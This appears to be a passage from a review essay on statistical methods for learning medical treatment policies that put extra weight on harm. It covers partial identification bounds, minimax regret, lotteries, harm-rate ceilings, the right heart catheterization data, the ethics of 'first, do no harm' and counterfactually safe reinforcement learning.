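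Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, study outcomes with a few ordered levels, such as poor, fair and good health. With J levels there are J² pairs of potential outcomes, and a user would have to value each one. Zhang et al. instead divide people into two groups, those who do strictly better with treatment and everyone else, and again find that minimax regret depends on the midpoint of the bounds. They also smooth the kinks in the objective and correct the bias from estimation errors.

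This simplification is a problem for anyone concerned about harm, because "everyone else" includes both the people treatment harms and those it doesn't affect. Treatment 1 benefits 30% of patients and treatment 2 benefits 40%, so with full knowledge treatment 2 would score higher under this objective, even though some patients are fatally allergic to it.

With five actions instead of two, a good-or-bad outcome gives 32 strata, and the bounds no longer have a short formula. Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, computes them numerically. For each kind of patient, a solver looks for the stratum shares that match the observed rates and give the lowest score. Five actions can produce over 900,000 candidate solutions, compared with four for two actions, but standard solvers avoid checking them all. The method covers outcomes with a limited number of levels,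 not continuous ones. A smoothed version is easier to analyse statistically. With very heavy smoothing, it in effect assumes that the potential outcomes are independent, which would turn the range of 0 to 20% in the running example into a single figure of 10%.

Faster computation doesn't narrow the bounds. Koch and Imai warn in their paper on the axioms that working with bounds can be too conservative to recommend any policy, and that having more treatments often makes this worse. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) describes a similar problem where the average outcomes themselves are uncertain, because guarding against the worst outcome often means passing over treatments with high potential but wide bounds.

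### Treating some patients by lottery

Ben-Michael and colleagues consider only policies that make the same decision for everyone with the same characteristics, and they leave randomized policies to future work. Randomizing would not improve the result when policies are compared with never treating or always treating, but it can under minimax regret.

At a weight ratio of 4, treating all patients in the running example and treating none can each lead to a regret of 30 per hundred. Treating a random half limits the regret to 15, whether the drug harms nobody or 20 in every hundred. At a ratio of 5, the best lottery treats a random 37.5% of patients and cuts the largest regret from 30 to about 19. With lotteries, the share of patients treated falls gradually as the weight on harm rises, instead of changing abruptly at a ratio of 4.

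Other work on minimax regret also finds that the optimal policy can be fractional or randomized. In *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024), the solution under partial identification is to treat a share of people strictly between zero and one. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove for a broad class of problems that when partial identification is severe enough, infinitely many rules are optimal and all of them sometimes randomize. They single out the one that does so least often.

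A hospital may still not want a lottery. It would have to tell two patients with identical records that chance decided which of them got the drug, and the lottery would not direct the drug away from the patients it harms. But a lottery would produce new data on both options, which treating everyone or no one would not.

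## Choosing the weight on harm

If a hospital knows how many patients treatment 2 harms, it gives the drug at a weight ratio of 2 and withholds it at a ratio of 5, so the ratio determines whether anyone gets it. The same is true of right heart catheterization (RHC), which Ben-Michael and colleagues study using real records. In this procedure, a doctor threads a catheter into the pulmonary artery to help with diagnosis.

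### What the weight does to a real decision

RHC can lead to life-saving treatment, but a controversial 1996 study by Connors and co-authors found that it raised mortality on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the data from that study, which cover 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They count patients as survivors if they were alive after thirty days. After adjusting for differences between patients who did and didn't have RHC, they estimate that it raises mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. They can only adjust for recorded differences, so if doctors tended to use RHC on patients who were sicker in ways the records miss, the true effect is less harmful than the estimate.

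They fix u_g at 1 and vary u_l from 0.5 to 2, so that causing a death ranges from half as bad to twice as bad as failing to prevent one. Their simplest rules use only a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. Patients get RHC if their estimated chance of survival is below a cutoff, which can differ between those with and without a DNR order.

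Among patients without a DNR order, RHC appears to help those with less than a 50% or more than an 80% chance of survival. A single cutoff can't pick out both groups. With equal weights, the learned rule uses RHC for patients without an order whose chance of survival is below 50%, and for nobody with an order. As u_l falls, the cutoffs rise until almost all patients without an order and most patients with one get RHC, even though it makes them worse off on average. As u_l rises, the cutoffs fall until nobody gets it. Short decision trees based on ten clinical variables similarly go from treating almost everyone to treating almost no one as u_l rises.

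When the weight u_l passes 1, Ben-Michael and colleagues also switch the policy they compare against, from always using RHC to never using it. A hospital that compared against never using RHC at every weight would see little or no change between 0.5 and 1, because that comparison gives the ordinary rule whenever harm counts for less than benefit. Under minimax regret, the share of patients who get RHC varies less.

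A hypothetical group of patients makes the size of these effects clearer. Suppose that 30% of them die without RHC. At zero cost, each method would use RHC as long as the death rate with it is no higher than this:

| Weight ratio | Compared with always (below 1) or never (above 1) using RHC | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 24% | 27% |
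| 2 | 15% | 20% |

At a ratio of 0.5, the first method allows RHC even if it doubles the death rate. The data would be consistent with RHC saving all 30 patients who would have died without it and killing 60 others, and since each rescue counts twice as much as each killing, the two cancel out. At a ratio of 2, the same method allows RHC only if it at least halves the death rate. Few groups of patients are likely to benefit that much from a diagnostic procedure that raises mortality on average.

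One statement in the paper about minimax regret looks like a mistake. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that patients with a DNR order don't get RHC even at u_l = 0.5, but that those among them with a low chance of survival still get it at u_l = 2. Raising u_l makes RHC less attractive for every kind of patient, so apart from estimation error, anyone who gets it at 2 should also get it at 0.5. The statement about u_l = 2 probably refers to patients without a DNR order.

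### What each choice could cost

Ben-Michael and colleagues also express the decision-tree policies in terms of patients. For each policy, they estimate the largest share of all patients it could harm and the largest share it could deny a useful procedure:

| Policy | Denied a useful RHC, at most | Harmed by RHC, at most | Expected mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone gets RHC | Almost none | 30% | Highest |
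| Equal weights | Just over 18% | 6% | Lowest |
| Almost no one gets RHC | 25% | Almost none | In between |

These are upper limits, and the true shares could be much lower. But the differences between them can be used to estimate net lives saved, because the number of people a procedure saves minus the number it kills doesn't depend on the unknown harm probability. Compared with giving almost no one RHC, the policy with equal weights could save nearly 7 more patients in every hundred and kill 6, for a net gain of one life at most. Compared with giving almost everyone RHC, it avoids up to 24 deaths and forgoes up to 18 rescues, for a net gain of five or six lives. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that setting the weight on harm too low would lose several times as many lives here as setting it too high.

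It also explains why a modest weight on harm is enough to stop the procedure. In the worst case, RHC saves about 7 of the patients who get it under equal weights for every 6 it kills. A hospital that guards against that case would stop using RHC for the group as a whole at a weight ratio of about 1.2, but might still use it for some of those patients.

### The same number can mean very different things

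The effect of a harm-aversion coefficient depends on the size of the expected harm it multiplies. In the aripiprazole study, a coefficient of 100 lowered the best dose by only about a tenth. Expected harm at the ordinary dose was so small that even this coefficient gave a penalty of only half a point on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points. With RHC, a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to a weight ratio of 2, is enough to rule out the procedure. It gives a penalty of up to 6 lives per hundred patients, compared with a net gain of at most one life per hundred.

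The difference arises mainly because Richens and colleagues assumed away nearly all the harm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed as much as the data allow. It has little to do with how dangerous the drug and the catheter are. A doctor who holds the same views about harm in both cases could therefore need quite different coefficients for the two methods.

If the penalty applies to the size of the harm, the unit of measurement doesn't affect which decisions a given λ leads to. Measuring survival in days instead of weeks, for example, makes benefit and harm both seven times larger. The unit does matter if the penalty applies to the probability of harm, as in one of the objectives for continuous outcomes. A penalty of 5 is then equivalent to five days or five weeks of survival, depending on the unit.

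How the hospital codes outcomes can reverse the decision. The tuberculosis example of Sawant and Stensrud shows how. If untreated, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. With strong antibiotics nobody dies, but half of the patients develop an extensively drug-resistant form of the disease, and the other half recover after some side effects. Sawant and Stensrud score the possible results from 1 to 6:

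| Result | Score | Untreated | Strong antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |

The other two scores, 3 and 6, are for results that don't occur here. The average score is 3.5 with or without the antibiotics, so their expected benefit equals their expected harm, and any λ above zero rules them out. But if the hospital counts only survival, the antibiotics save one patient in six and harm nobody, so no λ rules them out.

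The thirty-day limit in the RHC study is also a coding choice. A patient who would live for 31 days with the catheter and 29 without it counts as saved. If the catheter makes a patient die on day 5 instead of day 25, that patient counts as unaffected, and the weight on harm doesn't apply.

The meaning of a coefficient also depends on the default action. If RHC is standard care and therefore the default, λ = 1 gives a weight ratio of 0.5 instead of 2. If the hospital also compares policies with always using RHC, the highest acceptable death rate in the group where 30% die without RHC would then be 60% instead of 15%. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a coefficient that worked well elsewhere will suit them.

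### Deriving the weight from the Hippocratic Oath

Bordley (2009), in *The Hippocratic Oath, Effect Size, and Utility Theory*, tries to derive the doctor's utility function from the Oath. Bordley proposes that a doctor should choose the treatment most likely to leave the patient at least as well off as an untreated patient, whose outcome is also uncertain. Bordley shows that this rule determines a utility function, so nobody has to pick a weight. Papers on counterfactual utilities often cite the article to support giving harm extra weight.

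The rule gives less support than those citations suggest, at least when the only outcomes are life and death. Bordley says the doctor can estimate the utility with a measure similar to "stochastic superiority", which compares a randomly chosen treated patient with a different, untreated one. Under treatment 2, the treated patient does worse only if they die (20%) and the untreated patient survives (50%), so the chance of doing no worse is 90%. Treatment 1 has the same survival rate and also scores 90%. With two outcomes, the rule just favours whichever option has the higher survival rate.

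If the comparison is instead with what would have happened to the same patient without treatment, the chance of doing no worse is 100% minus the harm probability. Treatment 1 scores 100% and treatment 2 scores 90%. Giving no treatment also scores 100%, because an untreated patient can't do worse than they would have done untreated. No drug could beat that score, however much it helped, so this reading gives benefit no weight. The earlier reading does count benefit, but it gives harm no extra weight.

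Bordley also notes that the resulting utility function "need not reflect the patient's utility function". It depends on the patient's circumstances, but specifying it doesn't require asking what the patient wants.

### Asking doctors

A more direct way to find a weight is to ask people for it. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) ask a doctor to rate, each from 0 to 100, the regret of failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need and the regret of giving one that the patient turned out not to need. They prefer rating scales to established methods such as the standard gamble, which take longer, are harder to understand and can give biased answers. They use two scales instead of one to capture the trade-off between the two mistakes.

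Suppose a doctor gives the first regret 60 and the second 30. The doctor then considers failing to treat twice as bad as treating unnecessarily. The threshold for treatment is

1 / (1 + 60/30) = 33%

and the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of having the disease is at least that high. (Tsalatsanis and colleagues say that a doctor who feels no regret about unnecessary treatment should treat only when certain of the disease. Their formula implies the opposite, because the threshold falls towards zero as that regret shrinks.)

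These ratings can't serve directly as u_g and u_l. In this method, a treatment is unnecessary if the patient doesn't have the disease, and many such patients would be unharmed by it. The doctor's rating of 30 therefore covers treatments that do nothing as well as treatments that kill. A weight on harm would require questions about one patient who died of the treatment and would have lived without it, and another who died untreated and would have lived with it. Doctors almost never learn that a patient belonged to either group, so they would have to imagine the regret.

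The answers would also need to be more precise than a rating scale is likely to allow. Suppose a doctor rates both regrets at 60, for a ratio of 1, but could just as easily have rated either one 10 points higher or lower. The ratio could then range from 50/70 to 70/50, or about 0.7 to 1.4. In the group where 30% die without RHC, the highest acceptable death rate would range from 42% down to 21% under the first method in the table.

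Another problem is that asking about regret may change people's preferences. *Anticipated regret in shared decision-making* describes an experiment in which people used a decision aid to choose between two operations for breast cancer. Of the 96 people who got the standard version, 77% chose lumpectomy over mastectomy, compared with 91% of the 88 whose version also addressed regret. They were choosing an operation, not a weight, but the result makes it hard to assume that people have a fixed attitude to regret that can be measured without changing it.

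The question is simpler for a hypothetical population with known strata. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients, a free drug kills 10 who would have lived without it. How many others must it save before a doctor would give it to all 1,000? A doctor who answers 30 gives harm three times the weight of benefit.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki prove that a person's counterfactual utility is unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, if the person can rank every combination of policy and population in a way that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. This is a reason to ask about imaginary populations, because choices within a single real population can't separate a person's values from their beliefs. A doctor who refuses a drug might weight harm heavily, or might weight it normally and believe that the drug harms many people.

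### Showing the consequences

An analyst could show a decision maker the range of policies from the RHC study and let them choose one, instead of asking them for a ratio. Most people would probably find it easier to compare the three policies in the table of consequences than to say whether their weight ratio is 1.2 or 1.5. The decision maker should see expected mortality alongside the two kinds of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues plot mortality separately in the supplement, so a reader who looks only at their main trade-off curve won't see that equal weights give the lowest mortality.

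The choice doesn't reveal the decision maker's weight, though, because the curve shows only the worst case. Someone who prefers the policy with equal weights to giving almost no one RHC has a weight ratio of at most about 1.2 if they believe the worst case, in which RHC saves 7 patients and kills 6. The ratio could be as high as 1.3 if they believe RHC saves 4 and kills 3, and it could be anything if they believe RHC saves one and kills nobody. This doesn't matter much if the hospital only wants to adopt the chosen policy, but it does if the hospital wants to reuse the weight for another treatment, or for the same treatment once better data have narrowed the bounds.

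### Asking the patient

*Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* describes an online tool for hospice referral that asks patients or their surrogates the two regret questions. The scales use drawings of faces to show degrees of regret, as some pain scales do. At the end, the tool displays a summary of the answers for the patient to check.

A policy could use each patient's own ratio as another recorded characteristic, so a hospital would no longer need a single ratio for everyone. This would be easy for a hospital that compares policies with never treating. It could tell patients that the drug in the running example divides the death rate by 2.5, and those whose ratio is 2.5 or lower would take it.

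Asking patients how much weight to put on harm is hard in intensive care, because many are too ill to answer. Some have a DNR order, which gives partial information about their preferences by recording what kind of care they do not want. In the RHC study, the order helps predict who will benefit from the procedure but does not affect the weights.

### Does "first, do no harm" support a higher weight?

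The main ethical argument for weighting harm above benefit is the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the principle implies a heavier penalty for causing the death of a patient who would otherwise survive than for withholding a life-saving treatment. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki apply it to a doctor choosing between an experimental drug, with 86% survival, and standard care, with 83%. If survival under one option is independent of survival under the other, the drug saves about 14% of patients and kills about 12% who would have survived under standard care. They think a doctor could reasonably stay with standard care, in keeping with the Hippocratic principle.

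They also mention that the doctor may fear a malpractice suit. This fear may well explain how some doctors behave, but acting on it serves the doctor rather than the patient.

Mikhaeil (2026), in *The Application Matters*, answers this argument from the history and ethics of medicine. Mikhaeil wrote the Russian roulette criticism with Andrew Gelman, and concedes that the criticism rests on intuition. People may find an asymmetric utility absurd in Russian roulette but sensible in a hospital. Mikhaeil therefore examines whether doctors' ethics call for a heavier weight on harm.

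The maxim has little authority of its own. It isn't part of the Hippocratic Oath, as Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* also points out. Mikhaeil relies on a 2005 paper by the pharmacologist Cedric Smith, who traced the phrase to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. The earliest printed source Smith found was a book by Thomas Inman from around 1860. Morris, in *Do no harm*, disputes this date and says that medical writers were regularly quoting the Latin version half a century earlier. The exact date matters much less for the weight on harm than Mikhaeil's point that the phrase comes without a larger ethical framework to explain how to interpret it.

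Taken literally, the maxim would also be a bad guide. Mikhaeil quotes the American physician Louis Lasagna, who warned that a doctor who followed it strictly would have to deny everyone important therapy, since only inert remedies are certain to do no harm. A literal reading amounts to an unlimited weight on harm. Under the minimax method, a hospital that used this weight and compared policies with never treating could approve a treatment only if nobody died on it or nobody survived without it. Even a sugar pill would usually fail, because survival rates alone can't rule out that it saves some patients and kills equally many others. Mikhaeil acknowledges that nobody in this literature wants an unlimited weight, but the maxim doesn't indicate whether a finite weight should be 1.1 or 10.

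The closest Hippocratic text is a line in *Epidemics* that puts helping first, telling doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". In one article, the doctor LeCroy calls the Latin maxim an "outdated lie". An editor's note to the article cites the scholar Jonsen, who found that the Greek has nothing corresponding to the word "first".

Mikhaeil reads the line as part of a professional ethic about a doctor's character and duties to each patient, not the outcomes of a policy. He adopts Lynn Jansen's interpretation that doctors should try to promote a patient's overall well-being but reject any course of action that would harm the patient medically. This limit on what a doctor may do doesn't translate easily into a rate at which rescues can make up for deaths.

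It is also unclear whether such a limit would rule out treatment 2. Sawant and Stensrud define a treatment as harmful if it gives lower expected utility than standard care. By that definition, treatment 2 is harmless when the alternative is no treatment because, as far as anyone can tell in advance, it raises each patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%. RHC is harmful on average, and a doctor should reserve it for groups that do better with it. "Do no harm" then leads to the ordinary rule with equal weights. The line from *Epidemics* does not favour the counterfactual definition over this one.

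At the start of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues raise the trolley problem and the view that killing is worse than letting die. That view doesn't match the harm probability very well, though it looks like a firmer basis for the asymmetry. A doctor who objects to killing has reason to object to all 20 deaths that treatment 2 causes in every hundred patients, whereas a counterfactual utility puts the extra weight on only 10. One reader who commented on Mikhaeil's post rejects the distinction between killing and letting die, because a doctor who withholds a treatment is also making a decision that can cause or prevent harm.

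Koch, Imai and Strzalecki can repeat their answer to the Russian roulette objection, that a utility function only records the decision maker's own values. This position is consistent, but it fits poorly with the appeal to "do no harm". If the asymmetry is a principle of medical ethics, it should apply to every doctor, and its supporters should explain where it comes from and how strong it is. Other doctors and patients can ignore it if it is only a personal preference.

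Mikhaeil thinks the patient's values should determine the weight on harm. The bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino warned doctors not to "confuse technical with moral authority", and Mikhaeil concludes that statisticians should perhaps stop trying to optimize treatment decisions. They should estimate benefits and risks more accurately and leave the weighing to patients and their doctors. Mikhaeil also wants them to work more on unequal access to care, and cites recent oaths at Weill Cornell, Pittsburgh and Harvard that emphasize justice or equity. Mikhaeil admits that this selection is not representative.

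This is good advice for a patient who can take part in the decision, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to write a protocol for unconscious patients. The hospital has to choose a weight, since even maximizing survival implies a ratio of 1. In the RHC data, that ratio gives the lowest expected mortality of the policies compared. A hospital that chose a higher ratio would be accepting extra deaths, and "first, do no harm" is too vague to justify them.

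## Capping the harm rate, and penalizing harm over many steps

A hospital that can't settle on a weight for harm could instead limit how many patients it harms, for example to 5 in every 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this version of the problem in the *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities"*. The best policy minimizes the number of people left untreated whom treatment would have saved. It must also keep within a limit on the harm rate, which is the share of the whole population that the policy harms, and a second limit on the share it treats.

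### A 10% ceiling in the running example

In the running example, treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, and the trial is compatible with treatment harming anywhere from 0 to 20% of those who receive it. Suppose the hospital wants a harm rate of at most 10% even in the worst case. It can then treat half of its patients, since 20% of half is 10%. The patients' records are all alike, so it has to choose that half by lottery. Survival is then 65%, 15 points lower than if everyone were treated.

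If the drug is treatment 1, which harms nobody, the hospital gives up those 15 lives per hundred without preventing any harm. If it is treatment 2, to which some patients are fatally allergic, the ceiling protects 5 patients per hundred whom the drug would have killed but loses 20 whom it would have saved. The true harm rate is then 5%, half of what the ceiling allows.

No weight on harm makes this lottery the only optimal policy. A hospital that guards against the worst case and compares policies with never treating will treat everyone if the weight ratio is below 2.5 and nobody if it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, it is indifferent between treating everyone, nobody or any share in between. The ceiling therefore leaves fewer people untreated than a ratio of 3 would, but more than a ratio of 2 would.

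### When a ceiling and a weight agree

With more varied patients, ceilings and weights usually match, because a ceiling acts like a price. Suppose that each harmed person cancels out m rescues. For some value of m, a hospital with no ceiling would choose to stop at the same harm rate. This value is called a Lagrange multiplier. Minimizing missed benefits is the same as maximizing rescues, so at zero cost the hospital treats a group when

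e10 − m·e01 ≥ 0

This is the asymmetric rule with a weight ratio of m. The limit on the number treated adds a penalty for each treatment, which has the same role as the cost c.

In this version, harm counts only through the ceiling. If the ceiling is loose, m can fall below 1, and the hospital may treat a group in which the drug saves 10% and kills 20%. Most later methods avoid this by maximizing average survival under the ceiling. Average survival already counts each harm once, so the weight ratio can't fall below 1. The ceiling's Lagrange multiplier is then the harm-aversion coefficient λ, which equals the weight ratio minus one.

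Ben-Michael and colleagues match ceilings on the harm rate to weights when the comparison policy treats everyone or no one. They cannot do this for minimax regret, where the relative weights on τ and e01 depend on quantities that cannot be identified from data.

Treatment 1 shows the match when doctors can sort patients into two equal groups, the first with a 95% chance of surviving untreated and the second with a 5% chance. The drug could harm at most 2% of the first group and 5% of the second.

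| Ceiling on worst-case harm rate | Who gets treatment 1 | Survival | Weight ratio with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% or more | Everyone | 80% | Up to 2.5 |
| 2.5% | Only patients with a poor prognosis | 78.5% | 2.5 to 12.4 |
| 0% | Nobody | 50% | Above 12.4 |

A ceiling on the harm rate is easier to state than a weight on harm because it is a share of people. A hospital board can discuss whether 3 harmed patients in 100 is too many without knowing what a weight ratio is. But the board can't check afterwards whether the hospital kept to the limit, because nobody learns which patients were harmed.

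The same ceiling can also imply very different weights. With a 3% ceiling, the hospital in the table treats everyone with a poor prognosis and half of the others, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. If nine in ten of its patients had a poor prognosis, it could treat only two thirds of them under the same ceiling, and the ratio would be 12.4. Under a ceiling, each patient's treatment depends on how many other patients use up the allowed harm, and not just on their own prospects as it would with a weight.

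### Treatment rules with a capped harm rate

Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, turn the ceiling into a learning method for yes-or-no treatments and good-or-bad outcomes. They maximize average survival under a ceiling on the harm rate and prove that the best rule treats a person when

τ > β·e01

Here β is the penalty that brings the harm rate down to the ceiling, and it has the same role as λ. If the ordinary rule's harm rate is already at or below the ceiling, β is zero and the rule stays the same.

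The algorithm estimates the average effect and harm probability for each kind of patient, then tries a grid of values for β until the estimated harm rate meets the ceiling.

The paper's formula for converting Ben-Michael and colleagues' weights into a ceiling appears to be wrong. Like λ, β should equal the ratio of the weight on harm to the weight on benefit, minus one. Wu and colleagues instead divide the weight on harm by the difference between the two weights, and require benefit to have the larger weight. Someone who counts benefit twice as heavily as harm would then get β = 1, which is the correct value for someone who counts harm twice as heavily as benefit.

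Wu and colleagues offer several ways to calculate the harm probability that the method needs. The first assumes that, among people with the same characteristics, survival with treatment is independent of survival without it. In the running example this gives 10%, so the hospital can treat everyone under a 10% ceiling. If the two outcomes are positively correlated, as is often plausible, 10% is too high, which only makes the rule more cautious than necessary.

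The "pessimistic" strategy uses the upper bound of 20% and treats half. As a middle option, an expert can supply a minimum for the correlation. In the running example, 20% are harmed if the correlation is −0.5, 10% if it is 0, and nobody if it is 0.5. If the expert is sure that the correlation is at least 0.1, the worst case falls to 8%. This reduces inaction, but the trial cannot show whether the expert is right.

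A fourth strategy, called "conservative", is less safe than its name suggests. It caps patients' harm bounds at a chosen percentile, such as the 90th. The 90% is the share of patients whose bounds stay unchanged, so it doesn't support Wu and colleagues' claim that the true harm rate stays under the ceiling with 90% probability. Suppose that the drug's harm bound is 5% for 90% of patients and 40% for the rest. The strategy counts 5% for everyone, so a 5% ceiling permits treating them all, although the worst-case harm rate is 8.5%.

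In simulations with 1,000 people and a 5% ceiling, the harm rate fell from about 15% under the ordinary rule to about 5%, while the share with good outcomes fell from 56% to 52%. Avoiding ten harms meant giving up about 14 rescues, which is worthwhile only if a harm is given more than roughly 1.4 times the weight of a rescue. When the expert's minimum of 0.1 was false, the harm rate was slightly above the ceiling.

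Wu and colleagues also return to the RHC data. Doctors used the procedure on 38% of patients, with an estimated harm rate between 5.5% and 7.9%, depending on the assumption about correlation. Under a 5% ceiling, the pessimistic and conservative rules assign it to a similar share, 38% to 40%, but to different patients, with better predicted outcomes and less estimated harm than under the doctors' decisions. A 2% ceiling sharply reduces the share treated.

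Their ordinary rule would use RHC on 75% of patients, which is hard to reconcile with Ben-Michael and colleagues' estimate that RHC raises mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average. If three quarters of patients benefited, mortality in the remaining quarter would have to rise by more than 18 points on average. The comparisons between rules may still hold, but the figures are weak evidence about who should have the procedure.

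The paper's opening example doesn't show the need for a ceiling either. Xigris, a sepsis drug, lowered 28-day mortality by 6 percentage points in a trial but raised the rate of serious bleeding, and its maker withdrew it in 2011. A ceiling on deaths caused by the drug would not cover bleeding, because bleeding is a separate outcome. According to the regulator's notice, which the paper cites, the maker withdrew Xigris because it had not shown a survival benefit, and an ordinary rule would account for that too.

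### Changing a policy that is already in place

Hospitals rarely start from no treatment. Scauda and colleagues begin with the policy already in use, which may involve several treatments, and look for the change that raises the average outcome most while keeping worst-case harm under a limit. They measure harm against the treatment each person currently gets.

The solution ranks groups of patients by a score, which is the average gain from switching a group to its best treatment divided by the worst-case harm of the switch. The hospital switches the group with the highest score first and continues down the list until it reaches the limit. Adding one to the score gives the highest weight ratio at which the switch would still be worthwhile in the worst case.

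Their example has two groups of patients and three treatments, numbered 0 to 2. Treatment 1 is best for group A and treatment 2 for group B.

| Group and current treatment | Success now | Success with best treatment | Gain | Worst-case harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 40 | 5 | 8 |
| B, treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| A, treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
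| A, treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 45 | 20 | 2.25 |

The harm limit puts patients with a 55% success rate ahead of patients with a 15% success rate, although ranking by average gain alone would reverse that order. Scauda and colleagues accept this because they want to protect the people whom a change would make worse off, who may not be the people who are worst off to begin with.

Patients who switch go straight to their best treatment, which the paper calls "leapfrogging". Moving group B from treatment 0 to treatment 1 would gain 10 points and could harm up to 35% of the group, while moving them to treatment 2 would gain 40 points and could harm at most 5%. When the outcome is either good or bad, a better treatment never has a higher worst-case harm, because fewer people do badly on it, so an intermediate step has no advantage.

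The result can fail when the outcome has more than two levels. Suppose that the current treatment gives 0 points to 70% of patients and 2 points to 30%. A second treatment gives everyone 1 point, and a third gives 0 points to 40% and 2 points to 60%. Switching everyone to the second raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with a worst-case harm of 0.3 points. Switching two thirds of patients to the third raises the average by the same amount, but with a worst-case harm of 0.4 points. To rule this out, Scauda and colleagues require that, for each level of the outcome, the best treatment give patients at least as high a chance of reaching it as any other treatment does.

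They apply the ranking to I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial, using data from 987 patients across ten treatment arms and four tumour subtypes. The outcome is whether the tumour responded completely. The top priority by average gain is to move patients with triple-negative tumours off the control treatment. The worst-case harm score places three control groups in its top tier, including the triple-negative group. They also suggest that regulators could use such tiers to help decide which treatments to discontinue for a subtype.

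There is currently too little data for that. With the trial's actual sample sizes, Scauda and colleagues expect to identify only about half of the true top three or top six groups. The trial also changed its assignment probabilities as results came in, so the raw response rates may not reflect the treatments' effects. The researchers warn against using the analysis as clinical advice.

Like any objective that takes current practice as its default, the method favors the status quo, whether that is action or inaction. Suppose a hospital gives everyone treatment 2. Even if treatment 1 raised survival to 81%, switching to it would score only about 0.05, because the switch could harm 19% of patients for a gain of one percentage point in survival. Every patient would still be treated, but with the drug that can cause a fatal allergic reaction.

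### Limits that do not assume the worst about individuals

Limiting harm to groups avoids the unidentifiable strata. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2023) does this by limiting the "average conditional risk". This is the risk that a new policy gives a group of similar people worse results, on average, than the existing policy, averaged over all groups. The learned policy has the best expected outcome among policies that keep this average risk below a chosen level.

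In the running example, a large trial makes it almost certain that treatment raises average survival in the single group it covers. The average conditional risk is then close to zero for both drugs, and the hospital treats everyone. If doctors could identify the patients with a 95% chance of surviving untreated, treatment 2 would count as risky for them, because it lowers their survival to 80%. The method withholds treatment only where a group's average effect is bad or uncertain. It reduces inaction as more data shrink the uncertainty, but it does so by ignoring harm hidden in a group's average.

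In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski (2024) keep individual harm in the objective and put safety ahead of efficacy, but use a likelihood instead of the worst case. They calculate the probability of a trial's exact result under each possible mix of always survivors, responders, harmed people and never survivors among the participants. The calculation relies on random assignment and on the participants being a fixed, finite group.

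In a trial with two people, this can reveal something that survival rates miss. One person gets the drug, the other doesn't, and both survive. They could be a responder who got the drug and a person it would have harmed who didn't get it. The result rules out an always survivor and a never survivor, because the never survivor would have died. Both pairs have the same survival rates with the drug and without it, so those rates alone couldn't tell them apart.

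The advantage is small in the running example. Suppose that ten of 20 patients get the drug, eight of them survive, and five of the ten untreated patients survive. Suppose also that the survival rates with and without the drug across all 20 patients match these. The probability of this result is 16.4% if the drug harms none of the 20 patients, 14.0% if it harms two, and 16.4% if it harms four. The result is equally probable under the safest and the most dangerous possibilities, and a larger trial doesn't change this. A Bayesian rule would depend heavily on what the hospital believed before the trial.

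Christy and Kowalski find that, in samples of 2 to 50 people, their rules can outperform a rule based on the bounds, by both maximin and maximum regret. Their rules do better because they don't treat every possibility within the bounds as equally worth guarding against. This can reduce inaction, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Penalizing harm at every step

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, each of which affects the patient's condition at the next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that learns policies for such series, usually by maximizing the total outcome with later steps counted for less. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty for harm from the outcome at every step:

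utility = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that the action chosen at a step gives a worse outcome at that step than a reference action would for a patient in the same state. In one example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication twice, with medication as the reference. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30, but half of the decisions are harmful. Switching to medication for the second decision lowers the total to 29 and the share of harmful decisions to a quarter.

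To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues first estimate the average outcome and its spread for each action and state. They then assume that the two potential outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The harm rate is the probability that their difference is below zero. The user must supply ρ, and Li and colleagues recommend trying several values.

The harm rate depends heavily on the choice of ρ. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 and outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 under either action. The harm rate is then 24% at ρ = 0, 16% at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1.

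The method subtracts the penalties from the recorded outcomes, then runs a standard learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, on the adjusted data. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the value of each action in each state, including the value of what is likely to follow.

The method counts harm one step at a time, which can give a very different result from measuring harm over the whole course. An operation that leaves a patient 2 points worse off this month but 5 points better off next month counts as harmful this month. A drug that leaves the patient 1 point better off now but damages their later health may never count as harmful, because at later steps the method compares actions only for a patient whose health is already damaged. It never compares that patient's health with what it would have been without the drug.

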